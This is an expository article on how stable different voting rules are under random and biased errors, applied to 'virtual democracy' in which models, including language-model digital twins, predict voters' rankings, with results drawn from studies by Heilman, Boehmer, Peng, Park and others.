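In 2005 Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved that, among rules that give each option an equal chance of winning and no voter much influence, none is more stable than majority in a large electorate. A voter's influence is the probability that switching their vote would change the outcome. Under majority rule with n voters, it is about √(2/(πn)) (Heilman 2021, *Designing Stable Elections*), or roughly one in ten thousand with a hundred million voters. With 23 equal voters, the number in the food-donation project, it is 17%, so the theorem describes such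 a panel only approximately.

The proof first replaces the votes with normally distributed numbers, which hardly affects the stability of a rule if no voter has much influence. The rule then divides space into two regions, and corrupting the votes moves a point in that space by a small random amount. By Borell's inequality, a result in geometry, the point is least likely to cross the boundary between the regions if the boundary is flat. A flat boundary corresponds to a weighted vote, and majority rule is a weighted vote with equal weights.

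The theorem implies that some familiar systems are less stable than majority vote. Heilman reports that random corruption is more than four times as likely to change the result under the US electoral college as under a majority vote. Among balanced rules, majority vote is also the best against an adversary who can change a fixed number of votes, though it is unclear whether this holds for more than two options.

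### Plurality with three or more options

Subhash Khot and colleagues conjectured in 2004 that plurality is the most stable rule for three or more options, under the same two conditions. With three options, the normal approximation represents the vote totals as a point in a plane, which plurality divides into three sectors of 120 degrees. If the conjecture is true, a small random move is less likely to cross the boundaries of these sectors than those of any other division into three equal parts.

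Mathematicians have proved only part of it. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) covers three options when q is above 90%. Heilman (2026) lowered that threshold to 60% in August, in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*. The limit as q shrinks to zero corresponds to a solved problem about dividing space with the least boundary, but everything between that limit and 60% is open, including the low values of q one would hope for in practice.

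The conjecture was still largely open for four or more options in late October, according to Heilman's *On the Propeller Conjecture* (2026). That paper simplifies OpenAI's recent proof of a related conjecture. The proof doesn't settle this one because the related conjecture lets the options have unequal chances of winning. Heilman considers the version with equal chances beyond current methods.

### Borda count among rules that use whole rankings

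Plurality can elect an option that loses every head-to-head contest. Suppose four voters rank a, b, c; three rank b, c, a; and two rank c, b, a. Option a wins under plurality with four first places, although it loses to both b and c by five votes to four.

Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, therefore added the Condorcet loser criterion, which forbids electing an option that loses every head-to-head contest. Borda count meets this criterion because such an option gets fewer than half the Borda points available to it, which puts it below the average score, so it cannot win. Heilman conjectured that Borda count is the most stable balanced rule that meets the criterion and gives no voter much influence.

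The paper proves that the Borda conjecture follows from the plurality conjecture. In a large random electorate, Borda totals and first-place totals have the same distribution under the normal approximation, apart from scale. Both rules also divide the space in the same way, so they are equally stable in the limit. If no balanced rule is more stable than plurality, none is more stable than Borda count, even among rules that don't meet the extra criterion. Combined with the 2026 result, this proves the Borda conjecture for three options when q is at least 60%.

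With three options and ρ = 1 − q, a formula in Heilman's 2026 paper gives the chance that the winner changes under either rule:

2/3 − (3/(4π²)) × ( arccos(−ρ)² − arccos(ρ/2)² )

This is 6.7% at q = 1% and 20.9% at q = 10%. In this setting, Borda count can use the whole ranking and still be at least as stable as plurality.

### Simulated rates, and what ties do to them

Heilman also simulated several rules. The table shows how often the winner changed.

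| Rule | 3 options, q = 1% | 3 options, q = 10% | 4 options, q = 1% | 4 options, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant-runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6% | 24.3% | – | – |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

The small differences between plurality and Borda count are probably due to sampling or to the limited number of voters, since the two rules are theoretically equal in a large electorate.

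In the simulation, Copeland's method changes its result much more often than the other rules, mostly because of ties. With three options and random votes, the majorities form a cycle in about 8.8% of large elections, and all three options then tie. If a fresh random draw settles each tie, two-thirds of these elections get a different winner even when no vote changes. The paper doesn't state how the simulation broke ties, but if it used random draws, a normal approximation for a large electorate predicts that 11.8% of results change at q = 1%, almost exactly the simulated figure. More than a third of these changes occur in elections that have a cycle both before and after the errors, where the draw alone changes the winner.

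With three options, the Kemeny rule and ranked pairs both resolve a cycle by overriding the narrowest of the three majorities, so they choose the same winner unless there is a tie. The same approximation gives about 7.1% for both, which matches the simulated Kemeny rate. The higher simulated rate for ranked pairs must therefore come from ties or some other feature of the simulation.

With three options and 1% corruption, a majority-based rule that uses the votes to resolve cycles changes its winner more often than Borda count, but by less than half a percentage point. That difference is very small to base a choice of voting rule on.

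### Five rules under Mallows noise

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, used errors much closer to those of virtual democracy. They replaced each ranking with one drawn from a Mallows model centred on it, as Kahng and colleagues do. They generated elections with 10 options and 100 voters, then raised the noise until the original winner's chance of winning fell below 50%.

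Copeland's method and Borda count changed their result least often under random errors, followed by Bucklin's rule, instant-runoff and plurality. Bucklin's rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until some option has the support of more than half the voters.

The gap was widest when the original rankings were completely random. On the paper's noise scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the average breaking point was around 0.2 for plurality and instant-runoff and around 0.4 for Copeland's method, Borda count and Bucklin's rule. The expected share of wrong pairs is half the noise value, so the typical winner was at risk of changing once average pairwise accuracy fell to about 90% under the first two rules and about 80% under the other three. The food-donation models' accuracy, at about 83%, falls between these levels.

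Copeland's method comes first here and last in Heilman's table, partly because the two papers treat ties differently. With ten options, Copeland scores are whole numbers from −9 to 9, so several options often share the top score. Boehmer and colleagues count the original winner as still winning if it ties for first place. Their measure also covers only elections that start with a single winner, which excludes many close elections under Copeland's method but few under Borda count, where exact ties are rarer. Heilman's simulation breaks ties at random and counts a tie against the rule when the draw picks a different option. Copeland's small lead over Borda count here may therefore depend on how Boehmer and colleagues treat ties.

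Boehmer and colleagues give an example that suggests why plurality is the most stable rule in one study and the least robust in the other, a difference that ties can't explain. Suppose 50 voters rank *a* first and *b* second, while 49 rank *b* first and *a* last. If one of the 50 swaps *a* and *b*, *b* wins under plurality. With small errors, *a* could easily lose some first places but is unlikely to gain any from the 49 voters who rank it last.

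### Why the kind of error matters

In a large random electorate, the chance that errors reverse the order of two given options depends on a single correlation, r. It measures how closely a voter's contribution to one option's lead over the other in the predicted profile follows that voter's contribution in the true profile. The chance of a reversal is

arccos(r) / π

With random replacement, r equals 1 − q for first-place votes, Borda points and head-to-head votes. So no rule has an advantage on a single pair, and the differences in Heilman's table arise only when the rules use these comparisons to choose a winner.

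Mallows errors mostly swap two options that are next to each other in a voter's ranking. Such a swap lowers the higher option's Borda score by only one point, but if that option is the voter's favourite, it loses the voter's first-place vote. With ten options and φ = 0.5, r is 0.80 for Borda count, 0.68 for a head-to-head contest and 0.45 for plurality.

The table shows the resulting chances of a reversal. In the first row, q is chosen so that random replacement puts as many pairs in the wrong order as the Mallows errors do.

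| Type of error and way of counting | 10 options, φ = 0.5 (84% of pairs correct) | 380 options, φ = 0.95 (91% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, any of the three | 26% | 20% |
| Mallows errors, plurality | 35% | 48% |
| Mallows errors, head-to-head majority | 26% | 20% |
| Mallows errors, Borda count | 20% | 9% |

So Borda count's advantage over a majority count doesn't depend on extreme profiles like the 70–30 example. The advantage is moderate with ten options and large with 380, where plurality is nearly useless because a voter's true favourite stays in first place only 5% of the time.

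Heilman writes that the conjecture would be equivalent if errors swapped two randomly chosen options in a ranking instead of redrawing the whole ranking. This is true when the two options can be anywhere in the ranking, but not when errors mostly affect neighbouring options.

The Mallows version seems to approximate prediction errors better than random replacement, which leaves most ballots perfect and makes the rest worthless. At 83% accuracy, an average predicted ranking of 380 recipients puts about 12,000 pairs in the wrong order, so practically every ballot is somewhat wrong. A learned model is also more likely to confuse two options when the voter's utilities for them are close, and such options tend to be near each other in the ranking.

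All these percentages come from electorates in which every ranking is equally likely. They would be lower for voters who largely agree.

### The worst case for a single error

Ariel Procaccia, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gal Kaminka proposed an earlier measure of robustness in 2007. They swap a random pair of adjacent alternatives in one random voter's ranking and calculate the probability that the winner stays the same. A rule's score is the lowest such probability across all profiles.

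Plurality is very robust to a random swap of two neighbouring options in one ranking. With ten options, each ranking has nine neighbouring pairs, and only swapping first and second place can change the result. The winner therefore stays the same with probability at least 8/9, or 89%, on every profile.

Borda count does badly. Suppose ten voters' rankings of ten options form a complete cycle, so that each option appears once in each position. Every option then has 45 points, and option a wins on a tie-break. Swapping two adjacent options in any one ranking raises one of them to 46 points, making it the winner. A random swap raises a, and so keeps it as the winner, only 10% of the time.

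This measure is useful when votes are counted carefully, with only an occasional mistake, and one wants a guarantee that holds even in a near-tie. It is less suited to virtual democracy because almost every predicted ranking contains many errors.

### Rules that are stable for bad reasons

Many unreasonable rules are very stable. A rule that always gives the same answer is never affected by errors, and a dictatorship comes close, since only errors in one person's vote can affect it. With three options and q = 1%, the dictator's choice changes in 0.67% of cases, a tenth of the rate for plurality or Borda count. Under Mallows errors with ten options and φ = 0.5, copying one voter's predicted ranking reverses the order of a given pair 16% of the time, compared with 20% for Borda count.

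The theorem on two options excludes these rules by assumption. It requires balance, so the rule can't always give the same answer, and it limits each voter's influence, which excludes a dictator. Heilman points out, however, that a rule that always elects the minority's choice is exactly as stable as majority rule.

With three or more options, the most stable rule depends on the conditions it must meet. If the only conditions are balance and low influence, the conjectured answer is plurality. If the rule must also meet the Condorcet loser criterion, the conjectured answer is Borda count. If it must instead elect any option that beats all others head to head, Borda count no longer qualifies, and Heilman has no guess about which rule is most stable.

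High stability can be undesirable in a divided electorate. Suppose 52 of 100 voters share one ranking of ten options and the other 48 hold its exact reverse. Under instant-runoff, the majority's favourite is fairly safe, because its only serious rival is the minority's favourite, which the majority ranks last. Under Copeland's method, the majority's second choice wins if just three of the 52 swap their first and second choices. Boehmer and colleagues found that plurality and instant-runoff were better at keeping the original winner in such elections. They consider this a drawback, because the winner should not be too robust when the result depends on which camp happens to be slightly larger.

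## Prediction errors that are biased, shared or uneven across voters

The noise model used so far assumes that errors are independent across voters, favour no option and are equally common for everyone. If errors favour one option, or occur mainly among one side's supporters, adding voters can make the wrong result more certain.

### Two examples with two options

With two options, Borda count gives one point for each first place and nothing for second, so it always picks the majority's choice, as every majority-based rule does. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer x to y, and the software gets 20% of all votes wrong at random. The expected share of predicted votes for x is

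0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

By a normal approximation, x wins about 93% of the time with 100 voters and practically always with 1,000.

Now suppose the software mispredicts 20% of x's supporters and no one else. The predicted share for x falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and y wins about 74% of the time with 100 voters and 98% with 1,000. Yet the software now predicts 88% of all votes correctly, compared with 80% when the errors were random. An overall accuracy figure such as β therefore can't show whether the predictions will elect the right option.

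Unequal accuracy can do the same damage without any bias against x. Perhaps x appeals to people who answered few questions, so that the software predicts x's supporters with 60% accuracy and everyone else with 90%. Then x gets

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%

and y wins about 99% of the time with 100 voters. Average accuracy is 72%. If the software had predicted everyone with 72% accuracy, x would have won with an expected 54%.

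The effective weights from the majority counts explain the result. A voter whose model is right with probability a has a weight of 2a − 1, so 60 supporters of x count as 60 × 0.2 = 12 votes, and 40 supporters of y count as 40 × 0.8 = 32. In the food-donation project, measured accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, so in a choice between two recipients, the best-predicted participant's preference would count about seven times as much as the worst-predicted one's, even before the group weights are applied.

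No voting rule can correct these errors, because its only input is the predicted votes. A 40% predicted share for x could come from 60% support and bad predictions or from 40% support and perfect ones. In other kinds of vote, the choice of rule can still affect how much damage errors do. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, found that proportional rules for choosing several projects kept AI-predicted outcomes closer to human ones.

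### A bias towards one option on a longer list

With more options, Borda count and majority-based rules can respond differently to the same bias, but neither is safer in general. Suppose every voter's model ranks y three places too high. The table shows two electorates of 100 voters in which x should beat y under both rules.

| True rankings | Votes for x over y, true → predicted | Borda lead of x per voter, true → predicted |
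|---|---|---|
| 60 rank x ten places above y; 40 rank y ten places above x | 60 → 60 | 2.0 → −1.0 |
| 30 rank x two places above y; 30 rank x twenty places above y; 40 rank y five places above x | 60 → 30 | 4.6 → 1.3 |

In the upper row, the bias is too small to change any voter's order of the two options, but it adds up to three points per voter and reverses the Borda result. In the lower row, the bias reverses the order for the 30 voters who ranked the two close together, which reverses the majority result but not the Borda result.

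The food-donation models probably had a bias of this kind, because they couldn't represent some participants' preference for mid-sized organisations. These participants' models would tend to rank mid-sized organisations too low.

### How well language models stand in for individuals

Many newer systems give a language model information about a person and prompt it to answer as that person would, instead of fitting a small model to each person's choices. Researchers call the result a digital twin.

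The largest test so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). It used a public dataset in which over 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The researchers invited these people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. The language model GPT-4.1 then answered the new studies' questions once for each participant, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

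The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They also measured how closely differences between twins followed differences between people.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
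| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model was 75% accurate, but it was almost as accurate without any information about the person. The hundreds of extra answers mainly helped it tell people apart, though the correlation there was still weak. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

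Peng and colleagues describe five systematic distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average they were closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to the real person's.
- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to the answers based on demographics alone.
- **Uneven representation.** Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
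- **Ideological bias.** The twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- **Too much rationality.** They showed knowledge that the participants lacked, and fell for fewer reasoning errors in unfamiliar experiments.

These distortions violate the assumptions about noise. Uneven representation can produce the 60%–90% example, and ideological bias can produce one-sided errors. The lack of individuality means that the predictions for different voters share errors, because one language model produces them all.

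Shared errors limit how much a large electorate can help. If the errors for any two voters have correlation r, averaging over n voters reduces the noise only as much as averaging over

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters would. With r = 0.1, 100 voters are worth about nine independent ones, 1,000 are worth 9.9, and no number is worth more than ten. Peng and colleagues report a similar figure for their twins. The twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error one would expect from asking ten people at random. The studies had about 700 participants each.

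More recent results are more encouraging. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 Americans. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Given only demographics, the model matched 60.4% of answers, barely more than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. Given the interview and the survey data, it matched 72.8%. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

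Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the simulated sample, such as biased averages and too little variation. Compared with demographics alone, the richer information closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between simulated and real answers, but it didn't make the model's choices in economic games less rational or more accurate.

So detailed personal information clearly helps with some questions, even though Peng and colleagues' accuracy scores might suggest otherwise. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the social survey, while Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses. The questions also differed. The social survey covers politics, religion and family, which the interviews also explored (although the researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely), whereas many of Peng and colleagues' studies presented people with new situations.

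Virtual democracy should be easier in this respect, because people can answer the same kind of questions that the software will decide. Park and colleagues tested something similar by training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the target questions. The model reached 75.2% accuracy and closed a median of 69.3% of the gap. This training reduced the distortions but didn't eliminate them.

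### Errors that follow group lines

The real-world evidence closest to the two-option examples comes from American presidential elections. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how survey respondents had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each prompt gave the respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics.

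For the 5,141 voters in the 2020 survey, both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly. Claude's total for the Democrats was off by 3.1 percentage points and Llama's by 1.4. These totals don't show the larger errors within groups. The table gives Claude's predicted Democratic share minus the reported share, in percentage points.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
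| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

Claude exaggerated the difference between men and women about threefold. The total was fairly accurate because the errors for men and women partly cancelled out, but how much they cancel depends on who is voting. With the same errors as in 2020 but an electorate of 80% men, the predicted Democratic share would be off by about 8 points (0.8 × −10.6 + 0.2 × 3.5). Giving groups different voting weights, as the food-donation project did, can also make the errors cancel less.

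Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer preserved nearly all its mistakes, because it predicted the same vote every time for more than 99% of respondents. Qi and colleagues also tried instructing the model not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. In the 2020 data, this raised Claude's largest error for any racial group from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That group was Native American voters, and the survey included only 89 of them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

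Language models can also favour particular options when they give advice. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash which party each of 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election should vote for. They gave it each person's views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to that person. They compared its answers with those of a standard matching model, which picks the party whose positions are closest to the person's, counting important issues more heavily.

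Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, while the matching model recommended it to about 19%. Gemini recommended the far-left party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the matching model. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people who would have been recommended the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP by the matching model.

Gemini's task in this study was to advise people whom to support, not to predict how they had voted. Just under 15% of the respondents had voted for the AfD, but the difference between 15% and 29% is therefore not a prediction error. The comparison with the matching model is more informative, because Gemini and the model used the same answers on the same three issues. It suggests that a system that derives votes from people's stated views could tilt thousands of ballots towards the same option. The matching model is an imperfect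 standard, though, because it depends on experts' judgements of where the parties stand.

### People who contradict their own answers

Part of what looks like prediction error comes from the voters. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time.

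People chose the same patient at least 99% of the time in uncontroversial cases, but changed their answers around 10–18% of the time in controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered all six repeated questions consistently. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

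People's inconsistency limits what an accuracy figure can mean. Suppose somebody chooses patient A over patient B 86% of the time. Always predicting A is the best fixed prediction a model can make, but it will still be wrong 14% of the time. Two of the person's own answers will agree only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A model can therefore match people's answers more often than they match their own, so the 79.5% retest figure in Park and colleagues' study is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit on accuracy.

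Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 answers per session. When the researchers replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only about 89% of pairs. Even so, models of one person from different days can differ nearly as much as models of different people.

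For Borda count, this kind of noise is comparatively mild, because it mostly swaps options that are close together in a voter's ranking. But people may also have changed their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), another study of kidney allocation, points out that the right response depends on why a person's answers changed. If the variation is random, the software should average over all of the person's answers. If the person's opinion has changed, the old answers are out of date and the person needs to answer new questions.

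### Auditing by group and by option

An ordinary accuracy test counts mistakes, but an audit for one-sided errors must also record their direction, using answers that the software didn't learn from. Qi and colleagues subtract each group's real vote share from its predicted share and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The same calculation works for options. If mid-sized pantries win 50% of real comparisons but only 40% of predicted ones, the models underestimate how often people choose them.

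Smaller biases require more real answers to detect. If the software gets 15% of votes wrong, about 55 real answers from a group are enough to distinguish a 10-point bias from zero, but a 3-point bias requires more than 600. A panel with three staff members and six donors is too small to give reliable statistics about staff or donors in general. It can still test each participant's own model, though at 83% accuracy, an estimate based on 50 test questions has a standard error of about five points.

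An audit can sometimes reveal the cause of uneven errors. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the prompt, Claude's largest error for a gender group fell by 42%, and removing education reduced its largest error for an education group by 64%. But removing race increased the average error for racial groups by about 40%. None of these changes significantly reduced overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one prompt to another.

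### Correcting for known error rates

If an audit shows how often the software is right about each side's supporters, one can work backwards from the predicted vote. Let q be the predicted share for x, and let a and b be the accuracy for people who prefer x and y. The true share is then

(q − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the 60%–90% example, this gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 60%, which is correct. But if the audit's accuracy estimate for x's supporters had been 70% instead of 60%, the formula would give 50%, a tie. With 50 test answers, the standard error of a 60% accuracy figure is about seven points, so a ten-point error would not be unusual. If a + b is close to 1, the predictions carry almost no information and the formula becomes unreliable.

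When accuracy varies between voters but each voter's errors favour neither option, another possibility is to multiply each predicted vote by 1/(2a − 1), where a is now the accuracy of that voter's own model. In the same example, votes from the 60% models count 5 and votes from the 90% models count 1.25, which restores x's expected lead. The weighting also magnifies the noise. With 100 voters, x wins only about 70% of the time, and it takes around 1,000 voters to reach 95%. A model with 56% accuracy would get a weight of more than 8, although a 50-question test can't distinguish it from a coin toss. Asking that person more questions, or letting them cast their own vote, would be better.

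### Asking a sample of real voters

Collecting real votes from a random sample of voters avoids the need to know the error rates, because the result doesn't depend on the software's predictions. If 60% of the electorate prefers x, a sample of 25 voters chooses x about 85% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 98% of the time. Collecting real votes for every decision would defeat the purpose of virtual democracy, but it may be worthwhile for important decisions or occasional checks.

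Prediction-powered inference combines the sample with the predictions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use this formula, stated here for votes:

corrected share = λ × (predicted share among voters not asked) + average of (real vote − λ × predicted vote) among voters asked

A vote for x counts as 1 and a vote for y as 0. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the software predicts 40% for x among the voters who weren't asked. Of the 100 who were asked, 58% vote for x, but the software predicted 38%. With λ = 1, the corrected share is 40% + (58% − 38%) = 60%. With λ = 0, it is the sample's 58%.

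The formula removes the bias on average, but the predictions improve precision only if they track differences between voters. The largest proportional reduction in variance is the square of the correlation between real and predicted votes. In the 60%–90% example the correlation is 0.5, so the variance falls by at most 25%, and 100 real votes become as informative as about 133 without predictions. Setting λ = 1 in this example would give no gain.

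Real digital twins do much worse. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from the dataset that Peng and colleagues also used, and found a median correlation of 0.028 between people and their twins within each experimental condition. The highest correlation was 0.26, which is about as useful as having 7% more human answers. Replacing even a tenth of the human answers would require a correlation of about 0.32. In one experiment on how people react to the wording of a choice, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation between people and their twins was practically zero.

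Predictions seem more useful when they concern political preferences and few people have voted. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on language models that represent individual citizens, reports that adding predictions improved estimates of collective preferences when fewer than 30% of the voters had been sampled, but that accuracy still varied between citizens.

A correction may not work for other people or other decisions. In a second test, Wang and colleagues estimated how much American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. They measured the software's error in one sample and used it to correct predictions for another. With GPT-5.4, the average distance from the first sample's real figures fell from 26.5 points to 14.5 with 25 human answers, and to 3.7 with 500. With Llama 4 Scout, it stayed near 29 points however many answers they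 used. Nobody had asked the second sample these questions, so even GPT-5.4's results don't show that the correction was right for those people. The same problem arises in virtual democracy whenever a new decision involves options unlike those in the audit.

Corrections of this kind adjust totals rather than individual rankings, so they are easier to combine with Borda count than with a majority-based rule. With 380 options, Borda count needs 380 corrected averages, while a majority-based rule needs a corrected vote share for each of 72,010 pairs. Voters in the sample also wouldn't have to rank the whole list. An option's average Borda points depend only on how often voters prefer it to each of the others, so comparisons with randomly chosen rivals are enough to estimate that average.

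### Resisting a few badly corrupted rankings

Some errors affect only a few voters but ruin their rankings completely. A software bug might reverse the sign of one person's weight for travel time, or somebody might tamper with a model. Majority-based rules limit the damage because each ranking counts for one vote in any contest. If 60 of 100 voters prefer x to y, x still wins after nine of the 60 rankings are corrupted.

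Under Borda count, a single ranking can move the lead much further. Suppose there are 380 options and x leads y by ten points per voter. If three of 100 typical rankings change to put y first and x last, the lead shifts by about 3 × (10 + 379) / 100 = 11.7 points and y overtakes x. This matters most when voters rank two options close together, because even a large majority then produces a small Borda lead.

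Statisticians have designed estimators that tolerate such corruption. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, assume that all honest rankings come from one Mallows model, but that an adversary can inspect them and replace up to a share ε of them, where ε is below 10%. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the central ranking and estimating how the options' positions vary together, and uses each estimate to improve the other. With high probability, the distance between the estimated and true positions is at most proportional to

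ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ)

This limit doesn't grow with the number of options. When φ is low, a simple majority vote on each pair is already enough. At φ = 0.5, honest rankings put neighbouring options in the right order 66.7% of the time. Even if an adversary replaces a tenth of all rankings, choosing only ones that order the pair correctly, about 57% of the votes still favour the right order. The algorithm is useful mainly at higher noise levels, where corrupted votes could outweigh the small majority for the correct order.

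For m options, the guarantee requires on the order of (m/ε)² rankings, multiplied by logarithmic factors. With ε = 5%, (m/ε)² is 40,000 for ten options and about 58 million for 380, so a panel of 23 people is far too small.

More fundamentally, virtual democracy has no single central ranking for the method to find. If 8% of voters sincerely disagree with everyone else, their rankings can look just like corrupted ones, and the estimator would limit their influence on the result too.

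## Counting predicted probabilities instead of predicted rankings

A Thurstone-Mosteller model estimates how likely a voter is to prefer one option to another, but the food-donation system used only the order of the predicted utilities. It therefore ranked a pantry above its rival whether the voter would choose that pantry 51% or 99% of the time, and the ranking did not record the difference. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each voter's model as a probability distribution over rankings, where each probability expresses confidence that the voter holds that ranking. Sorting the options once discards that confidence. Newer systems do something similar. For example, *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) fits a probabilistic model to the past choices of absent voters, then converts it into a set of approved options before the vote.

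In the invented example of two pantries and a shelter, the predicted utilities were 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −0.1 for C. If σ√2 = 1 for the noise, the voter prefers B to A with probability Φ(0.3) = 62%, B to C with 66% and A to C with 54%. The ranking B, A, C gives the options 2, 1 and 0 Borda points. Adding up each option's probabilities of being preferred to the other two gives 1.27 for B, 0.92 for A and 0.80 for C. The order is the same, but this voter's scores are now much closer together.

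### Expected scores and margins

Let q_i(x, y) be the probability that voter i prefers x to y. The expected Borda score of x is the sum over all voters and all rival options:

S(x) = Σ_i Σ_y q_i(x, y)

The expected majority margin of x over y is

M(x, y) = Σ_i (2q_i(x, y) − 1)

A voter who is certain to prefer x adds 1 to this margin, one who is certain to prefer y subtracts 1, and one who is equally likely to prefer either adds nothing. Majority-based rules can use M in place of the ordinary lead in votes. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah (2016) prove that the Kemeny rule, applied to summed pairwise probabilities, finds the ranking with the fewest expected disagreements with the voters, so the software doesn't need the probability of any complete ranking.

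The two ways of counting can elect different options. Suppose 60 voters each have a 55% chance of preferring x, and 40 others each have a 95% chance of preferring y. If every prediction counts as a full vote, x wins by 60 to 40. Counting the probabilities instead gives x 60 × 0.55 + 40 × 0.05 = 35 expected votes, so y wins by 65 to 35.

Qi and colleagues point out that a full vote changes only when a probability crosses 50%, and then abruptly, whereas a sum of probabilities changes smoothly. They also prove that if several models each estimate a group's vote share to within some error, any weighted average of those estimates is within the same error. This is not guaranteed when the models are combined by majority vote.

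A third method draws one random ranking from each voter's distribution. Alipour and Goyal note that in a very large electorate, Borda count then picks an option with the highest expected Borda score. Adding up the probabilities directly gives the same result without random draws, which could change the winner in a panel of 23.

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) used probabilities to reconstruct the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They described each of 3,880 survey respondents to a language model, which returned the probability that the person had voted and the probability that they had chosen each party. They then split each respondent's vote among the parties in proportion to the party probabilities. They report that the totals came close to the official result, although they don't assume that the individual predictions are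 accurate.

### What calibration has to mean

Probabilities are calibrated if predictions made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time. Developers can check this on past cases, but calibration on average across those cases is not enough for a vote.

Suppose the software gives each of 100 voters a 70% chance of preferring x in each of many decisions. In half of those decisions 95 voters prefer x, and in the other half only 45 do. Voters prefer x 70% of the time overall, so the probabilities look calibrated. Yet the expected count of 70 is off by 25 votes every time, and half the time the wrong option wins. A larger electorate would not help, because in each decision the probabilities for all the voters are wrong in the same direction.

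For a vote, the probabilities have to be correct for these voters on this pair of options, given everything the software has learned about both. The uncertainty that remains must also be independent across voters. Under these conditions the expected margin is right on average, and the variance of its error is

Σ_i 4q_i(1 − q_i)

No voter adds more than 1 to this sum, so the standard deviation is at most √n votes. As the electorate grows from 100 to 10,000, this limit rises from 10 votes to 100, while the lead in a 70–30 split rises from 40 votes to 4,000. If the expected margin among 100 voters is zero or favors y, the chance that x actually leads by at least 40 votes is at most e^(−8), or about one in 3,000, but narrow majorities remain uncertain.

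The same argument works for Borda count. An option's total error has a standard deviation of at most (m − 1)√n/2 points, so the error per voter shrinks as the electorate grows. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a related result for Borda scores estimated from users' pairwise comparisons, with an error that falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

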